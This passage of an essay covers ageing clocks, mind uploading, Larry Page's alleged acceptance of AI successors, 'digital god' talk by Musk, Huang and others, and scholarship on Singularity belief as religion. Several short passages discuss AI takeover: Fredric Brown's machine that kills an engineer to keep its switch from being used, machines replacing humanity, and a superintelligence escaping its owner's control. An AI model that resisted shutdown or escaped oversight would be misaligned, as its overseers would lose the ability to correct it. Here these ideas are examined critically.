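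Researchers would therefore like to measure ageing without waiting for people to die. Ageing clocks estimate a person's biological age from molecules such as proteins in the blood. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) reports that six of these clocks gave younger readings in the rentosertib trial. But lung disease may make a clock read older, and treating the disease would then lower the reading even if the rest of the body aged as before. Amodei thinks a reliable measure of ageing may be the most important thing researchers lack.

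### Making cells younger

The best evidence that medicine could slow ageing comes from animals. Silencing one gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, and Amodei cites drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. These results show that the speed of ageing isn't fixed, but they may not apply to people, who already live about 30 times as long as mice.

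Cellular reprogramming is more ambitious because it aims to reverse ageing. Ageing changes the chemical marks that control which genes are active in a cell. Researchers can reset many of these marks by switching on a few genes that are normally active in embryos. If they leave the genes on for too long, the cell loses its specialised identity and may form a tumour.

Ledford (2026) reports in *World-first* that the first human trial of the method began in 2026. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes an eye doctor in California injecting the treatment, ER-100, into the left eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma. Life Biosciences (2026), which is running the trial, says it will mainly test safety, with some measurements of vision. In October, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reported signs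 that an experimental therapy had worked on ageing cells in the eye.

Restoring sight in an ageing eye would be an achievement and would show that the method can work in people, but it wouldn't make the rest of the patient younger. An eye is small and fairly self-contained, so doctors can treat it without exposing the whole body to the treatment. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by an expert on cancer cells, doubts that anyone can reprogramme all of a person's cells without serious side effects.

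### How to copy a brain

Uploading would avoid the need to repair an ageing body. Amodei thinks it is almost certainly possible in principle, but expects it to take longer than five to ten years even with powerful AI.

An engineer would start by scanning the brain. Current methods require dead tissue, which a machine cuts into slices a couple of thousand times thinner than a hair. An electron microscope photographs the slices, and software traces each neuron through them. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. The images took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, and its images would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes.

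Next comes a model of how each neuron behaves. One of the simplest is

τ dV/dt = (V₀ − V) + Σ wⱼsⱼ

where V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. Each sⱼ is a signal from another neuron, and wⱼ is the strength of that connection. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. A scan shows which neurons are connected and gives clues to how strongly. It doesn't directly show τ, the threshold or the way each w changes as a person learns, and without that last piece an upload could not form new memories.

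Finally, a computer has to run the model. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections. The largest supercomputers perform more than 10¹⁸ calculations a second, which is probably already fast enough if each connection carries about one signal a second and the simple equation is good enough. If the chemistry inside each cell matters, the computer might have to be many thousands of times more powerful.

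Researchers trying to emulate brains have got furthest with small animals. In 2024 an international group published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a working model in which every neuron had the same electrical properties. They correctly predicted many of the neurons that control feeding and grooming, a better result than many people had expected from such a crude model. The roundworm has only 302 neurons, which biologists mapped in 1986, but decades later modellers still could not reproduce all of its behaviour from the wiring. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and nobody is close to emulating one.

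### Whether the copy is the same person

Suppose a future scanner can copy a woman's brain without harming it, and a computer then runs the copy. The copy remembers walking into the clinic and is delighted to have escaped death. The woman walks out and will still die one day. She may be glad that the copy exists, but the scan has not extended her life.

Present methods would destroy her brain, so she would not be left alive as evidence that the copy is someone else. But it's hard to see how killing her could turn the copy into her.

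The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine records a man's body on Earth and builds a replica on Mars, but leaves the original with a damaged heart and a few days to live. Most people think the original is about to die. Parfit thought this mattered much less than it seems.

Parfit argued that if one person were identical to each of two copies, the copies would be identical to each other. They are plainly two people, so the original can't be identical to both. Yet each copy has everything the original could have wanted from a single successful copy, so making two can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right memories, character and intentions, whatever caused them, and that this person need not be identical to the original. On this view a replica is about as good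 as ordinary survival, although Parfit also thought ordinary survival involves less than people believe.

Chalmers's 2010 paper on the Singularity gives two opposing arguments about whether a person survives uploading. In the first, a scan produces a copy and leaves the original person alive. The copy is clearly someone else, and destroying the original wouldn't change that, so uploading by destroying the brain is death. In the second, surgeons replace 1 per cent of a patient's brain each month with electronic parts that do the same job. She goes on talking and working throughout, and she doesn't seem to die in any particular month. If she can survive this over eight years, she should be able to survive it over a day or a second, and a replacement that fast is much like destroying the brain and starting up a copy.

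Chalmers doesn't think either argument settles the matter, though he would be happy to be uploaded gradually. Gradual uploading seems the most cautious choice, but surgeons would have to replace billions of living neurons, which is much harder than scanning dead ones.

All this assumes that the upload is conscious. John Searle denied that running a program could be enough for that. Chalmers could ignore this objection when he argued for an intelligence explosion, but it matters a great deal here, because a program that behaved exactly like someone and felt nothing would not have saved them. Chalmers thinks that a system organised like a brain would have the same experiences. Asking the upload wouldn't show who was right, because in either case it would have the original's memories and would say, with apparent sincerity, that it had survived.

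If Parfit and Chalmers are right, uploads could be very hard to kill. Suppose someone keeps three copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction in any year, and promptly replaces any that are lost. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three in one year is one in a billion. But a single event, such as a war, a software fault or the bankruptcy of the company that stores them, could destroy all three. An upload would also depend on other people to pay for its electricity.

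### Merging with the machines

In a 2017 blog post called "The Merge", Altman wrote that he thought people and machines had already begun to merge, since phones and social media influence so much of what people do and feel. The next stage might be electrodes in the brain, or simply a close friendship with a chatbot. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humanity's best hope is to merge with the machines. Otherwise, people might create digital intelligence and then fade away.

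Musk has put money into a similar idea. His company Neuralink makes brain implants. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk told a court the company's goal was AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis".

Merging with a machine would do little by itself to prevent death, because the neurons around an implant keep ageing. Surgeons would have to keep replacing them with artificial ones until no biological neurons were left, which would amount to uploading the patient's mind gradually.

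Merging with machines might not prevent conflict either. If the machine half of a merged mind thinks thousands of times faster, the human half will either slow it down or have little to do. Something similar has already happened in chess. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but programs then improved so much that the person mostly got in the way.

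Supporters of merging can answer that the human half only needs to choose the goals. That works only if the machine half pursues those goals, and if engineers could guarantee that, people would have much less reason to fear separate machines.

### Larry Page and the case for successors

Some people would accept AI replacing humanity, and Musk says Larry Page is one of them. By Musk's account, Page also wanted to build a "digital god". Musk described a 2015 conversation with Page when he testified in Oakland, California, in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. In Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk recalls asking Page what would happen if AI killed everyone. He says Page had no objection "so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk says he called this insane and Page called him a "speciesist", an insult that Musk told the court is the reason OpenAI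 exists.

Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told". The version told in court rests on Musk's testimony, and he had reasons to tell it, because he was seeking more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft and the story presents him as the founder who cared about humanity. The physicist Max Tegmark also described a quarrel between Musk and Page, including the insult, in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Tegmark wrote that Page saw digital life as a natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the universe. A person could believe that without being content for everyone to die. Musk also testified that Page stopped speaking to him after he recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, to OpenAI, so the dispute over staff may have damaged their relationship as much as the one over philosophy.

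Philosophers take the idea behind the insult seriously, whatever Page said. Peter Singer made the word "speciesism" well known in the 1970s when he argued that an animal's pain matters as much as the same pain in a person. If machines can suffer or enjoy their lives, it would be hard to explain why being made of silicon should make their experiences matter less.

The roboticist Hans Moravec went further in *Mind Children* (1988) and described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, and new people will have taken their place. Most of us don't consider that a catastrophe. If our successors were machines that lived longer and better lives than we do, the future might contain far more happiness than humans could ever have.

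But children normally outlive their parents without killing them. Someone can believe that a machine's suffering counts as much as a human's and still object to machines exterminating people, just as Singer can object to one group of humans exterminating another. The accusation of speciesism would be fair against someone willing to torture a conscious machine for fun, but it isn't a good answer to someone who doesn't want to be killed.

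The philosopher Bernard Williams defended some loyalty to our own species. In "The Human Prejudice", he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who decide that the world would be better if they removed us. He thought that anyone who sided with the aliens because their reasoning was impartial would have misunderstood what ethics is for. Singer and his followers would reply that people have also defended racism by appealing to loyalty.

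Another objection should worry even people who don't care which species inherits the Earth. Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines could build a highly advanced civilisation in which nobody was conscious, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Replacing humanity with such a civilisation would destroy everything that matters according to Singer's argument. This outcome would be very difficult to rule out beforehand, because a machine trained on human writing can describe joy and pain convincingly whether or not it feels them.

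## What people mean by a "digital god"

A "digital god" is a superintelligence that the speaker credits with godlike knowledge or power. Musk did much to spread the phrase by using it to describe the machine he says Page wanted to build. Science-fiction writers had the idea before either man was born.

### From a short story to a podcast

In Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954), a story of fewer than 300 words, engineers link the computers of 96 billion planets into one machine that combines the knowledge of every galaxy. One of them asks it whether there is a God, a question no computer has been able to answer. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies. Another engineer leaps for the switch, but lightning from a clear sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

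The machine is a very large calculator at the start of the story and controls the weather by the end. Brown can leave out how it gained that power because he is writing a horror story, but anyone who predicts a real digital god has to explain it, since knowing a great deal is not the same as being able to throw lightning.

Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question", which appeared two years later, is gentler. Two technicians ask a computer whether anyone can reverse entropy, the gradual running down of the universe. It replies that it doesn't have enough data. For ten trillion years, people ask ever more powerful computers the same question and get the same reply. After the universe has died and the last human mind has merged with the machine, the machine finishes collecting data, works out the answer and says "Let there be light". It becomes godlike only once it has all the data there is, and then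 it does what people had asked.

Norbert Wiener took the comparison seriously in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The golem in the title is a clay figure that a rabbi in Prague brings to life in Jewish legend. Wiener thought that an inventor who builds a machine to play games against acts as a limited creator, and he asked whether a creator could lose to its own creature. The question was already practical because an IBM researcher had written a checkers program that improved with experience.

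Musk retold Brown's joke on 1 December 2026, in the first episode of "God Coded", a Tablet magazine podcast about faith and technology. The host, Liel Leibovitz, asked whether people were making an idol of AI. According to Huxiu, Musk said that if they weren't yet, they would be. He then told what he called an old joke in the field, in which scientists ask each new AI whether God exists until one AI answers that now he does. Musk's version, as reported in the press, leaves out the engineer who dies.

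### Who means it literally

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, has come closest to using "digital god" literally. In 2015 he founded a church called Way of the Future. Solon (2017) reported that its mission was to promote "the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society through understanding and worshipping it.

Even Levandowski didn't expect anything supernatural. Greg Epstein's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* quotes him as saying in 2017 that AI would "effectively be a god", though not one that "makes lightning or causes hurricanes". He used the word "god" because he could think of no better one for something a billion times smarter than the smartest person. He was committed to worship and to an enormous gap in intelligence, but not to control over lightning, the one power that Brown's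 machine displays.

The church later closed, and Levandowski revived it in 2023. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) passed on a report that it had already attracted a couple of thousand people. By then he described a more modest purpose for it, one that did not require a god. In remarks in Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI*, he called it "a mechanism" that would help people, including those in rural America, understand AI and influence how engineers build it.

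Musk uses the phrase more loosely. He told Fox News in 2023 that Page wanted digital superintelligence, or a "digital god". When Leibovitz raised the subject in December 2026, Musk replied that the idea of a digital god hadn't bothered him and that his worry was safety. The phrase may well be Musk's own description of what Page told him. If the description is accurate, Page was committed to building superintelligence, but we can't infer from it what he thinks of God. Musk has also said that a digital god will arrive before the courts settle the copyright lawsuits against AI companies, again meaning superintelligence.

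In San Francisco the phrase is a joke. Avital Balwit wrote in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* in May 2026 that people at parties often say AI researchers are "building God", which she admits sounds wildly grandiose. She is chief of staff to Amodei at Anthropic and has friends at the other companies, and she says no one she has met thinks they are making anything supernatural or divine. She has some reason to make her colleagues sound sensible, but she is also well placed to know. The joke still depends on a serious belief, since the people who tell it expect to build something enormously powerful and are a little embarrassed to say so.

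Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, criticized the idea in a 2024 interview, complaining that some people in the industry talked about building one true AI almost as if they thought they were creating God. He expected people to make and use many different AIs, which suited Meta because it was then giving its models away. He did not dispute that AI would become extremely powerful, and a year later he announced that superintelligence was in sight and promised everyone a personal one.

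### What an all-knowing machine would need

Jewish, Christian and Muslim philosophers have traditionally held that God is all-knowing, all-powerful, present everywhere, perfectly good and worthy of worship. Wiener thought "all-knowing" and "all-powerful" were "merely loose ways of asserting very great power and very great knowledge". Many theologians would disagree. The difference matters for a machine because very great knowledge is much easier to get than complete knowledge.

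Games show how much easier. Wiener pointed out that an omniscient being would find chess trivial, since it would already know the best move in every position. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions. Whenever an ordinary computer erases one bit of information, it must give off at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that erased only one bit for each chess position would use about 1.4 × 10²⁴ joules, which is more than 2,000 years of humanity's present energy consumption. The Sun gives off that much in less than a hundredth of a second, so a machine that could capture most of the Sun's light might really solve chess.

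Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ positions. Even if a shortcut let a machine solve the game by checking only the square root of that number, it would need the lifetime energy output of more than 10²⁰ stars like the Sun. A computer that erased almost no information could in principle use far less energy, but nobody knows how to build one on that scale. Yet in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best human players, without coming close to solving the game completely.

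More computing power wouldn't help with missing data. If someone burned the only copy of a letter in 1700, a superintelligence might guess its contents from the writer's other letters, but it would have no way to check. Any light that bounced off the page and escaped into space is now more than 300 light years away, and no one can catch up with it.

Chaos limits forecasts of much more than the weather. The planets are a good example because astronomers know the relevant laws extremely well. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found that a small error in the position of a planet like the Earth grows roughly as

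error = e₀ × 10^(t/10)

where e₀ is the error today and t is the time in millions of years. An error of 15 metres grows to 150 million kilometres in 100 million years. That is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so by then nobody could say where in its orbit the Earth would be.

People are also hard to predict because they can hear a prediction and defy it. If a contrary man hears a machine's prediction that he will order tea, he will order coffee. Even if the machine accurately models how he reacts to predictions, it can't give him a correct prediction of his order.

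A machine could still know far more than any person does. Doctors would welcome a machine that could diagnose every disease they can treat, even if it couldn't solve Go.

### Power, energy and the speed of light

Wiener recalls that scoffers at religious meetings like to ask whether God can make a stone so heavy that He cannot lift it. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas gave a general answer to such puzzles, that God can do anything that doesn't involve a contradiction. On this view, the laws of nature don't limit God, because God made them, but a superintelligence would have to obey them.

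A digital god would need energy. Musk told Leibovitz that if people captured even a small part of the Sun's energy and turned it efficiently into computing, the result would be a quadrillion times the intelligence of all human brains. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so 8.3 billion of them use about 166 billion watts. The Sun produces about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If chips were as efficient as brains, Musk's figure would take more than two fifths of the Sun's output. A small part would be enough only if chips became hundreds of times more efficient than brains, which physics seems to allow. Somebody would also have to build the collectors in space, and until then the machine would depend on power stations that people can switch off.

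The speed of light makes it hard for one mind to be everywhere. A signal travelling around the Earth's surface to the far side and back takes at least 0.13 seconds. People barely notice such a delay, but Vinge imagined minds that run a million times faster than ours, and the wait would feel like a day and a half to one of them. A message to Mars and back takes between about 6 and 45 minutes, depending on where the planets are, which would feel like 12 to 85 years to the same mind.

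A superintelligence spread over several planets would therefore behave less like one mind than like several minds exchanging messages. They would learn different things between messages and might come to disagree. Brown's machine answers at once, although a signal would take about 200,000 years to cross even our own galaxy and return.

On Earth the machine could run copies of itself in many places and watch through cameras and phones. That would give it a kind of presence through surveillance, but theologians mean more than this when they call God omnipresent. They hold that every place exists only because God sustains it.

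### People and chimpanzees

A machine could fall short of every one of these attributes and still look like a god to us. Musk thinks a superintelligence will regard our wars and alliances much as researchers regard chimpanzee troops that attack each other and make up a few days later. Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* (2026) adds that he thinks even trillions of people could not compete with it.

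The comparison depends only on the size of the gap. A vet can put a chimpanzee to sleep with a tranquilliser gun, which the animal will never understand. A logging company can cut down its forest for reasons it could not understand even if someone explained them. People have this power over chimpanzees even though people get sick and cannot predict earthquakes.

Musk's comparison gives us little reason to expect kindness. People have cut down much of the forest where chimpanzees live, mostly without meaning to harm them, and the species is now endangered. Other people go to great trouble to protect them. If Musk is right, our future will depend on the machines' goals, much as the future of chimpanzees now depends largely on what humans want.

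One important difference is that chimpanzees didn't build us, so they never had the chance to choose our aims, question us about our plans or decide not to make us. Engineers can do all of these things with a machine, at least before it becomes far more capable than they are. The comparison describes a world in which people have already lost control, but it doesn't show whether they will.

Musk himself doesn't think superintelligence would be godlike in every way. Unlike the God of the theologians, it might not survive on its own. He said nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence will be, while people are adaptable and hard to wipe out, so humanity should survive as a safeguard for the machines.

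### Why power doesn't bring goodness

Someone may call a machine a god because it is immensely powerful. Listeners who grew up with Judaism, Christianity or Islam are used to a God who is also good, so they may assume the machine would be good too, although nobody has given them a reason to think so. The ancient Greeks would have been less likely to make this mistake, because their god Zeus was very powerful but behaved appallingly.

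The opposite view is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant chemist can work on medicines or on nerve gas, and getting better at chemistry will not by itself make her prefer medicines.

The philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne argues that goodness follows from other divine attributes. He holds that a being with perfect knowledge would know which actions were good, and that if it were also perfectly free, no irrational desire could stop it from doing them, so it would always do good. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing that something is good must give every rational being a motive to do it. Even if Swinburne is right about God, his argument is hard to apply to a machine, which would have incomplete knowledge and whatever tendencies its training had given it.

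Wiener compared automation to the magic in old stories, which is dangerous because it grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. Similarly, a machine programmed to win a war game would pursue victory whatever the consequences, including the destruction of its own side, unless the programmer had included survival in the definition of victory.

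This objection needs some updating, because today's language models are good at working out what people mean, and any of them would guess that the couple wanted their son alive. But a machine can understand what people want without trying to bring it about, just as a con man can understand his victims without trying to help them.

Musk gave Leibovitz an example of a goal he considers promising, which he heard someone propose years ago at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico. The proposal was that AI should maximise the total freedom of action of all humanity, letting people do what they like as long as they don't harm others. A machine that took the word "total" literally might pursue this humane-sounding goal by greatly increasing the number of people, even if each of them had less freedom than people have now. Or it might give a few people extraordinary freedom and neglect the rest. The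 machine would also have to decide what counts as harm, which people have argued about for thousands of years.

Wiener advised keeping people involved throughout, so that they could see where the machine was heading and turn back. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first self-driving car unless it had a handle for taking over. He added that a failsafe device protects only against dangers its designers have recognised. The engineer in Brown's story had a switch, but nobody had considered what the machine might do to keep him from using it.

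### Whether anyone should worship it

Musk predicted that someone would inevitably worship AI because "people worship just about anything". He is probably right, and Levandowski had founded his church eleven years earlier. But the fact that people would worship a machine doesn't mean it would deserve worship.

For traditional believers, a digital god could not deserve worship even if it were a billion times smarter than any human, because people would still have made it. InfoVaticana's *Elon Musk* (2026), a Catholic commentary on the interview, describes the worship of AI as ordinary idolatry, the worship of a created thing instead of its Creator, and jokes that it is original sin with better bandwidth.

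Musk used the word "god" for makers too. Christianity Daily's *Elon Musk Sees “Good Chance” Humans Were Created* (2026) quotes him on Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot: "So I guess, to Optimus, we are the gods." Making something doesn't seem a good enough reason to be worshipped by it, since that would mean robots should worship us. Nor does superior intelligence, which would require us to worship smarter robots and presumably means most of us should already worship physicists.

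Wiener was more worried about people he called "gadget worshipers", who don't need a church. They admire machines for being fast and accurate, and they like having subordinates who never talk back. He suspected they also wanted to escape responsibility for dangerous decisions by handing them to a device they couldn't fully understand but took to be objective. A manager does this by sacking someone and saying the computer chose the name. Talk of a digital god makes this excuse sound better, because overruling something that knows everything seems presumptuous.

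### Jensen Huang's "God AI"

In January 2026, on the technology podcast No Priors, Huang gave a definition that people can compare with real systems. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* quotes him as saying that a God AI would understand human language, genomes, molecules, proteins, amino acids and physics "all supremely well". He said that it "just doesn't exist", that no researcher had any reasonable ability to create it, and that he didn't think any company believed it was close. He guessed that it would arrive someday, but on a "biblical" or "galactic" timescale.

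His definition covers only knowledge, and only part of it. A system could meet the definition without being able to move a physical object, and it could have any goals or none.

Huang's denial was also part of an argument that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world, which might scare off investors and encourage governments to regulate. Nvidia sells the chips, so it would lose money if either happened. Governments have little reason to act now if a God AI is galactically far away. Huang conceded that many of the people with gloomy forecasts were saying sensible things.

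By December 2026 AI had advanced a long way on parts of Huang's list. Musk told Leibovitz that AI already converses better than most people, and few users of the latest models would disagree. In physics, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the problems in the specialists' test, though even the best systems usually fail at whole research projects. Huang's timescale looks much too long for these two subjects.

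AI is further behind in biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acids, and its AlphaGenome predicts how changes in DNA affect the activity of genes. Both are built only for biology, and neither can predict whether a drug will work in patients.

A general model can run specialised programs as tools and explain the results, so one system can already cover most of the subjects on the list, though imperfectly. Huang didn't say what would count as understanding them "supremely well". If he meant answering clear questions better than nearly all human experts, engineers may achieve that fairly soon in several of these subjects. If the standard includes predicting what a new molecule will do in a human body, they will also need a lot of experimental data that nobody has collected yet.

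Huang doesn't want anyone to build a God AI. TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'* reports that he called the idea of a single all-purpose system under the control of one company or country "super unhelpful". His company would probably sell fewer chips if there were only one such system, but the worry is still reasonable. Unlike the God of the theologians, a God AI would have an owner, who would decide whose requests it granted unless it escaped control.

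## Whether belief in the Singularity is a religion

Few people who expect superintelligence pray to it or have joined a church like Levandowski's. Critics often call their belief a religion anyway, because it promises eternal life in a transformed world. Whether the critics are right depends partly on the definition of religion, which scholars have never agreed on.

### What counts as a religion

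In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion as belief in spiritual beings. By this definition the Singularity is not a religious idea, since a superintelligence would be a physical machine. Kurzweil comes closest to an exception. His 2005 book includes a dialogue with Bill Gates in which Kurzweil proposes a new religion and Gates asks whether it has a God. "Not yet, but there will be," Kurzweil answers. He expects intelligence to spread through the universe until the universe itself wakes up, so even this God would be made of ordinary matter.

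Tylor's definition has trouble with Buddhism, because gods matter little to some Buddhists. The sociologist Émile Durkheim raised this problem in 1912 and defined religion by what it does for people. He thought a religion was a set of beliefs and practices about sacred things that unites its followers in a moral community. An engineer who expects superintelligence by 2030 but keeps the belief private doesn't belong to such a community. The rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's writings on how to think more clearly, come closer. Many of them share houses in and around Berkeley, California, and since 2011 some have met each December for a Secular Solstice, with songs, speeches and a period of darkness. But Durkheim's definition also seems to cover nationalism, and perhaps devoted support for a football club.

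Other scholars doubt that all religions share any one feature. They borrow from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that games resemble each other the way relatives do, without a single trait common to all. Ninian Smart, who compared the world's religions, suggested looking for seven things: doctrines, stories, ethical rules, rituals, intense experiences, institutions, and sacred objects or places. Believers in the Singularity have doctrines, such as the law of accelerating returns, and many stories. They have had institutions, such as the Singularity Summit, but hardly any rituals.

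| Believer | Belief in gods or spirits | Moral community | Family resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who privately expects superintelligence by 2030 | No | No | Weak |
| Berkeley rationalist who attends the Secular Solstice | No | Arguably | Moderate |
| Mormon who expects technology to raise the dead | Yes | Yes | Strong |

The Mormon passes every test mainly because of her Mormon faith. Anyone who calls belief in the Singularity a religion needs to specify which definition and which believers they mean. Most scholars who have studied the resemblance to religion are more interested in where it came from.

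### Fedorov, Teilhard and the medieval monks

Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian who died in 1903, thought people themselves had a duty to use science to resurrect everyone who had ever died. Sons would restore their fathers by gathering the scattered particles of their bodies, and the fathers would restore their own fathers. The Earth would soon be full, so people would have to settle other planets. Fedorov argued from scripture and from justice, saying it was wrong for the living to enjoy progress that came from the sacrifices of the dead. He had no experimental evidence. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who later worked out the basic equation of rocket flight, studied as a teenager in the library where Fedorov worked, though it is unclear how much Fedorov influenced him.

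Kurzweil has a similar hope for his father, who died in 1970. He has kept boxes of his father's letters and papers so that a future AI can use them to build a replica. The replica might be convincing, but it couldn't include anything his father never wrote down and nobody remembers.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who studied fossils, used evidence more like Kurzweil's. He saw in the fossil record a long rise towards more complex nervous systems and greater consciousness. He expected the trend to continue until human minds joined in a single layer of thought around the Earth and finally converged on an "Omega Point", which he identified with Christ. His superiors wouldn't let him publish his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, and it came out only after his death in 1955. The biologist Peter Medawar wrote in a well-known review that Teilhard could be excused of dishonesty only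 because he had worked so hard to deceive himself first. Teilhard and Kurzweil both found a trend in the history of life and assumed that it would continue to an outcome they found attractive.

The historian David Noble looked much further back in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), drawing on the writings of monks, philosophers and engineers, starting with John Scotus Eriugena in the ninth century. Eriugena thought the mechanical arts were part of humanity's original likeness to God, so practising them could help restore what Adam had lost. Noble followed this idea through Francis Bacon and the Freemasons to the designers of nuclear weapons, spacecraft and AI. One of his modern examples is Buzz Aldrin, who took communion on the Moon.

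Noble showed that many inventors described their work in Christian terms, but it is harder to show that Christianity led them to invent. Nearly everyone in medieval Europe was a Christian, so the inventors would have been too, whatever their motives. Chinese inventors produced gunpowder, printing and the compass without Christianity.

### Geraci's comparison with the apocalypses

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison between old prophecies and new ones. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing and found all of them in popular science books about robots. In both, the writers feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to receive purified bodies so that they can live there.

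Geraci's ancient sources include 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch and the Book of Revelation, and his modern sources are mainly two books each by Moravec and Kurzweil (*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, 2010).

| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Evil powers rule and good people suffer | Brains learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| The new world | God's kingdom | A virtual world of intelligent machines |
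| New bodies | Glorified and angelic | Uploaded minds that can be copied |
| Why it is certain | God has planned it | Evolution and technology lead there |

Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death. He expected robots to give people a life of leisure, which Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden. Later, people would upload their minds, simulate the dead well enough to bring them back, and help turn the universe into one thinking computer. Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI*, which shares its title with his article, adds interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life.

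The table leaves out an important difference. 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, written after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, ask why God let the wicked win. In both, the new world begins with a judgement. Kurzweil's Singularity doesn't punish anyone, and he objects to the limits of biology rather than to an empire. The modern writers also disagree among themselves. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

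Geraci also argues that these beliefs come from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture, and he uses Japan as a contrast. In Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, spiritual power can be present in rocks, trees and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them. In 1928 the biologist Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton that looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some visitors prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood, although he said nobody could be sure that a robot would ever be conscious. Popular writers on Japanese robots often mention religion, but they don't usually promise that robots will help their readers live forever.

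The contrast is good evidence that religion affects how people welcome robots. It is weaker evidence that the Bible caused Kurzweil's forecast, because people have wanted to escape death in places where nobody had read Revelation. Chinese emperors, for example, swallowed mercury in the hope of living forever. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil says he began studying trends in technology to time his inventions for the market. He grants that his conclusions resemble religious hopes but denies that he was looking for a substitute faith.

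Theologians have noticed the resemblance too. Cole-Turner (2012) compared Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, an American evangelical whose 1970 bestseller, *The Late Great Planet Earth*, matched biblical prophecies to current events. CTNS, a centre for theology and science in Berkeley, quotes the theologian William Grassie, who calls the Singularity movement "a kind of secular religion" and "science fiction as social movement".

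### People who feel blessed by an algorithm

In *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler studied what ordinary people say about AI by collecting every tweet she could find that used the title phrase between September 2014 and October 2019. She read all 181 and sorted them into seven types, with some overlap. Many came from people whose videos had unexpectedly found an audience or who liked the music Spotify had chosen for them. The best-known tweet quoted a driver for the taxi company Lyft, who said he had "been blessed by the algorithm" because its software had given him good jobs all day.

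Only 26 of the tweets, about one in seven, contained any religious element beyond the phrase itself, such as altars, prayers or "algorithm gods". Some of these were plainly jokes. Singler thinks the jokes matter because parody and metaphor can help make a new religious movement seem legitimate. She cautions that 181 tweets don't prove a trend. They are also weak evidence of belief in the Singularity, since a driver can feel at the mercy of Lyft's software without expecting it to become superintelligent. But they do show how easily people use religious language for a system that affects their income and whose workings they can't see.

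Singler also studied openly religious groups. Giulio Prisco, a founder of the Turing Church, writes that people will find gods among the stars, build gods, become gods and resurrect the dead. He thinks existing religions could serve as "viral vectors" for spiritual ideas based on science. Prisco claims in IEET's *Virtually Sacred, by Robert Geraci* that a growing number of transhumanists regard transhumanism as a religion.

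Others dislike the comparison. In 2002 Mitchell Howe answered questions about the "Sysop", an idea from Yudkowsky's early writings for a superintelligence that would run the world much as a systems operator runs a computer network. Howe denied that it would be a god, because it would not expect worship, could not claim to have created the universe and would take orders from mortals. These are fair differences from the God of the theologians, but not all of them apply to every god, since Zeus didn't create the universe in Greek myth either.

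### Salvation by technology

Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, compares the whole culture of technology with religion, mostly using interviews and anecdotes. His best example is Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist who runs a health supplement company. When asked about the resurrection of the dead and the Singularity, Cannon replied, "In my mind they're the same thing."

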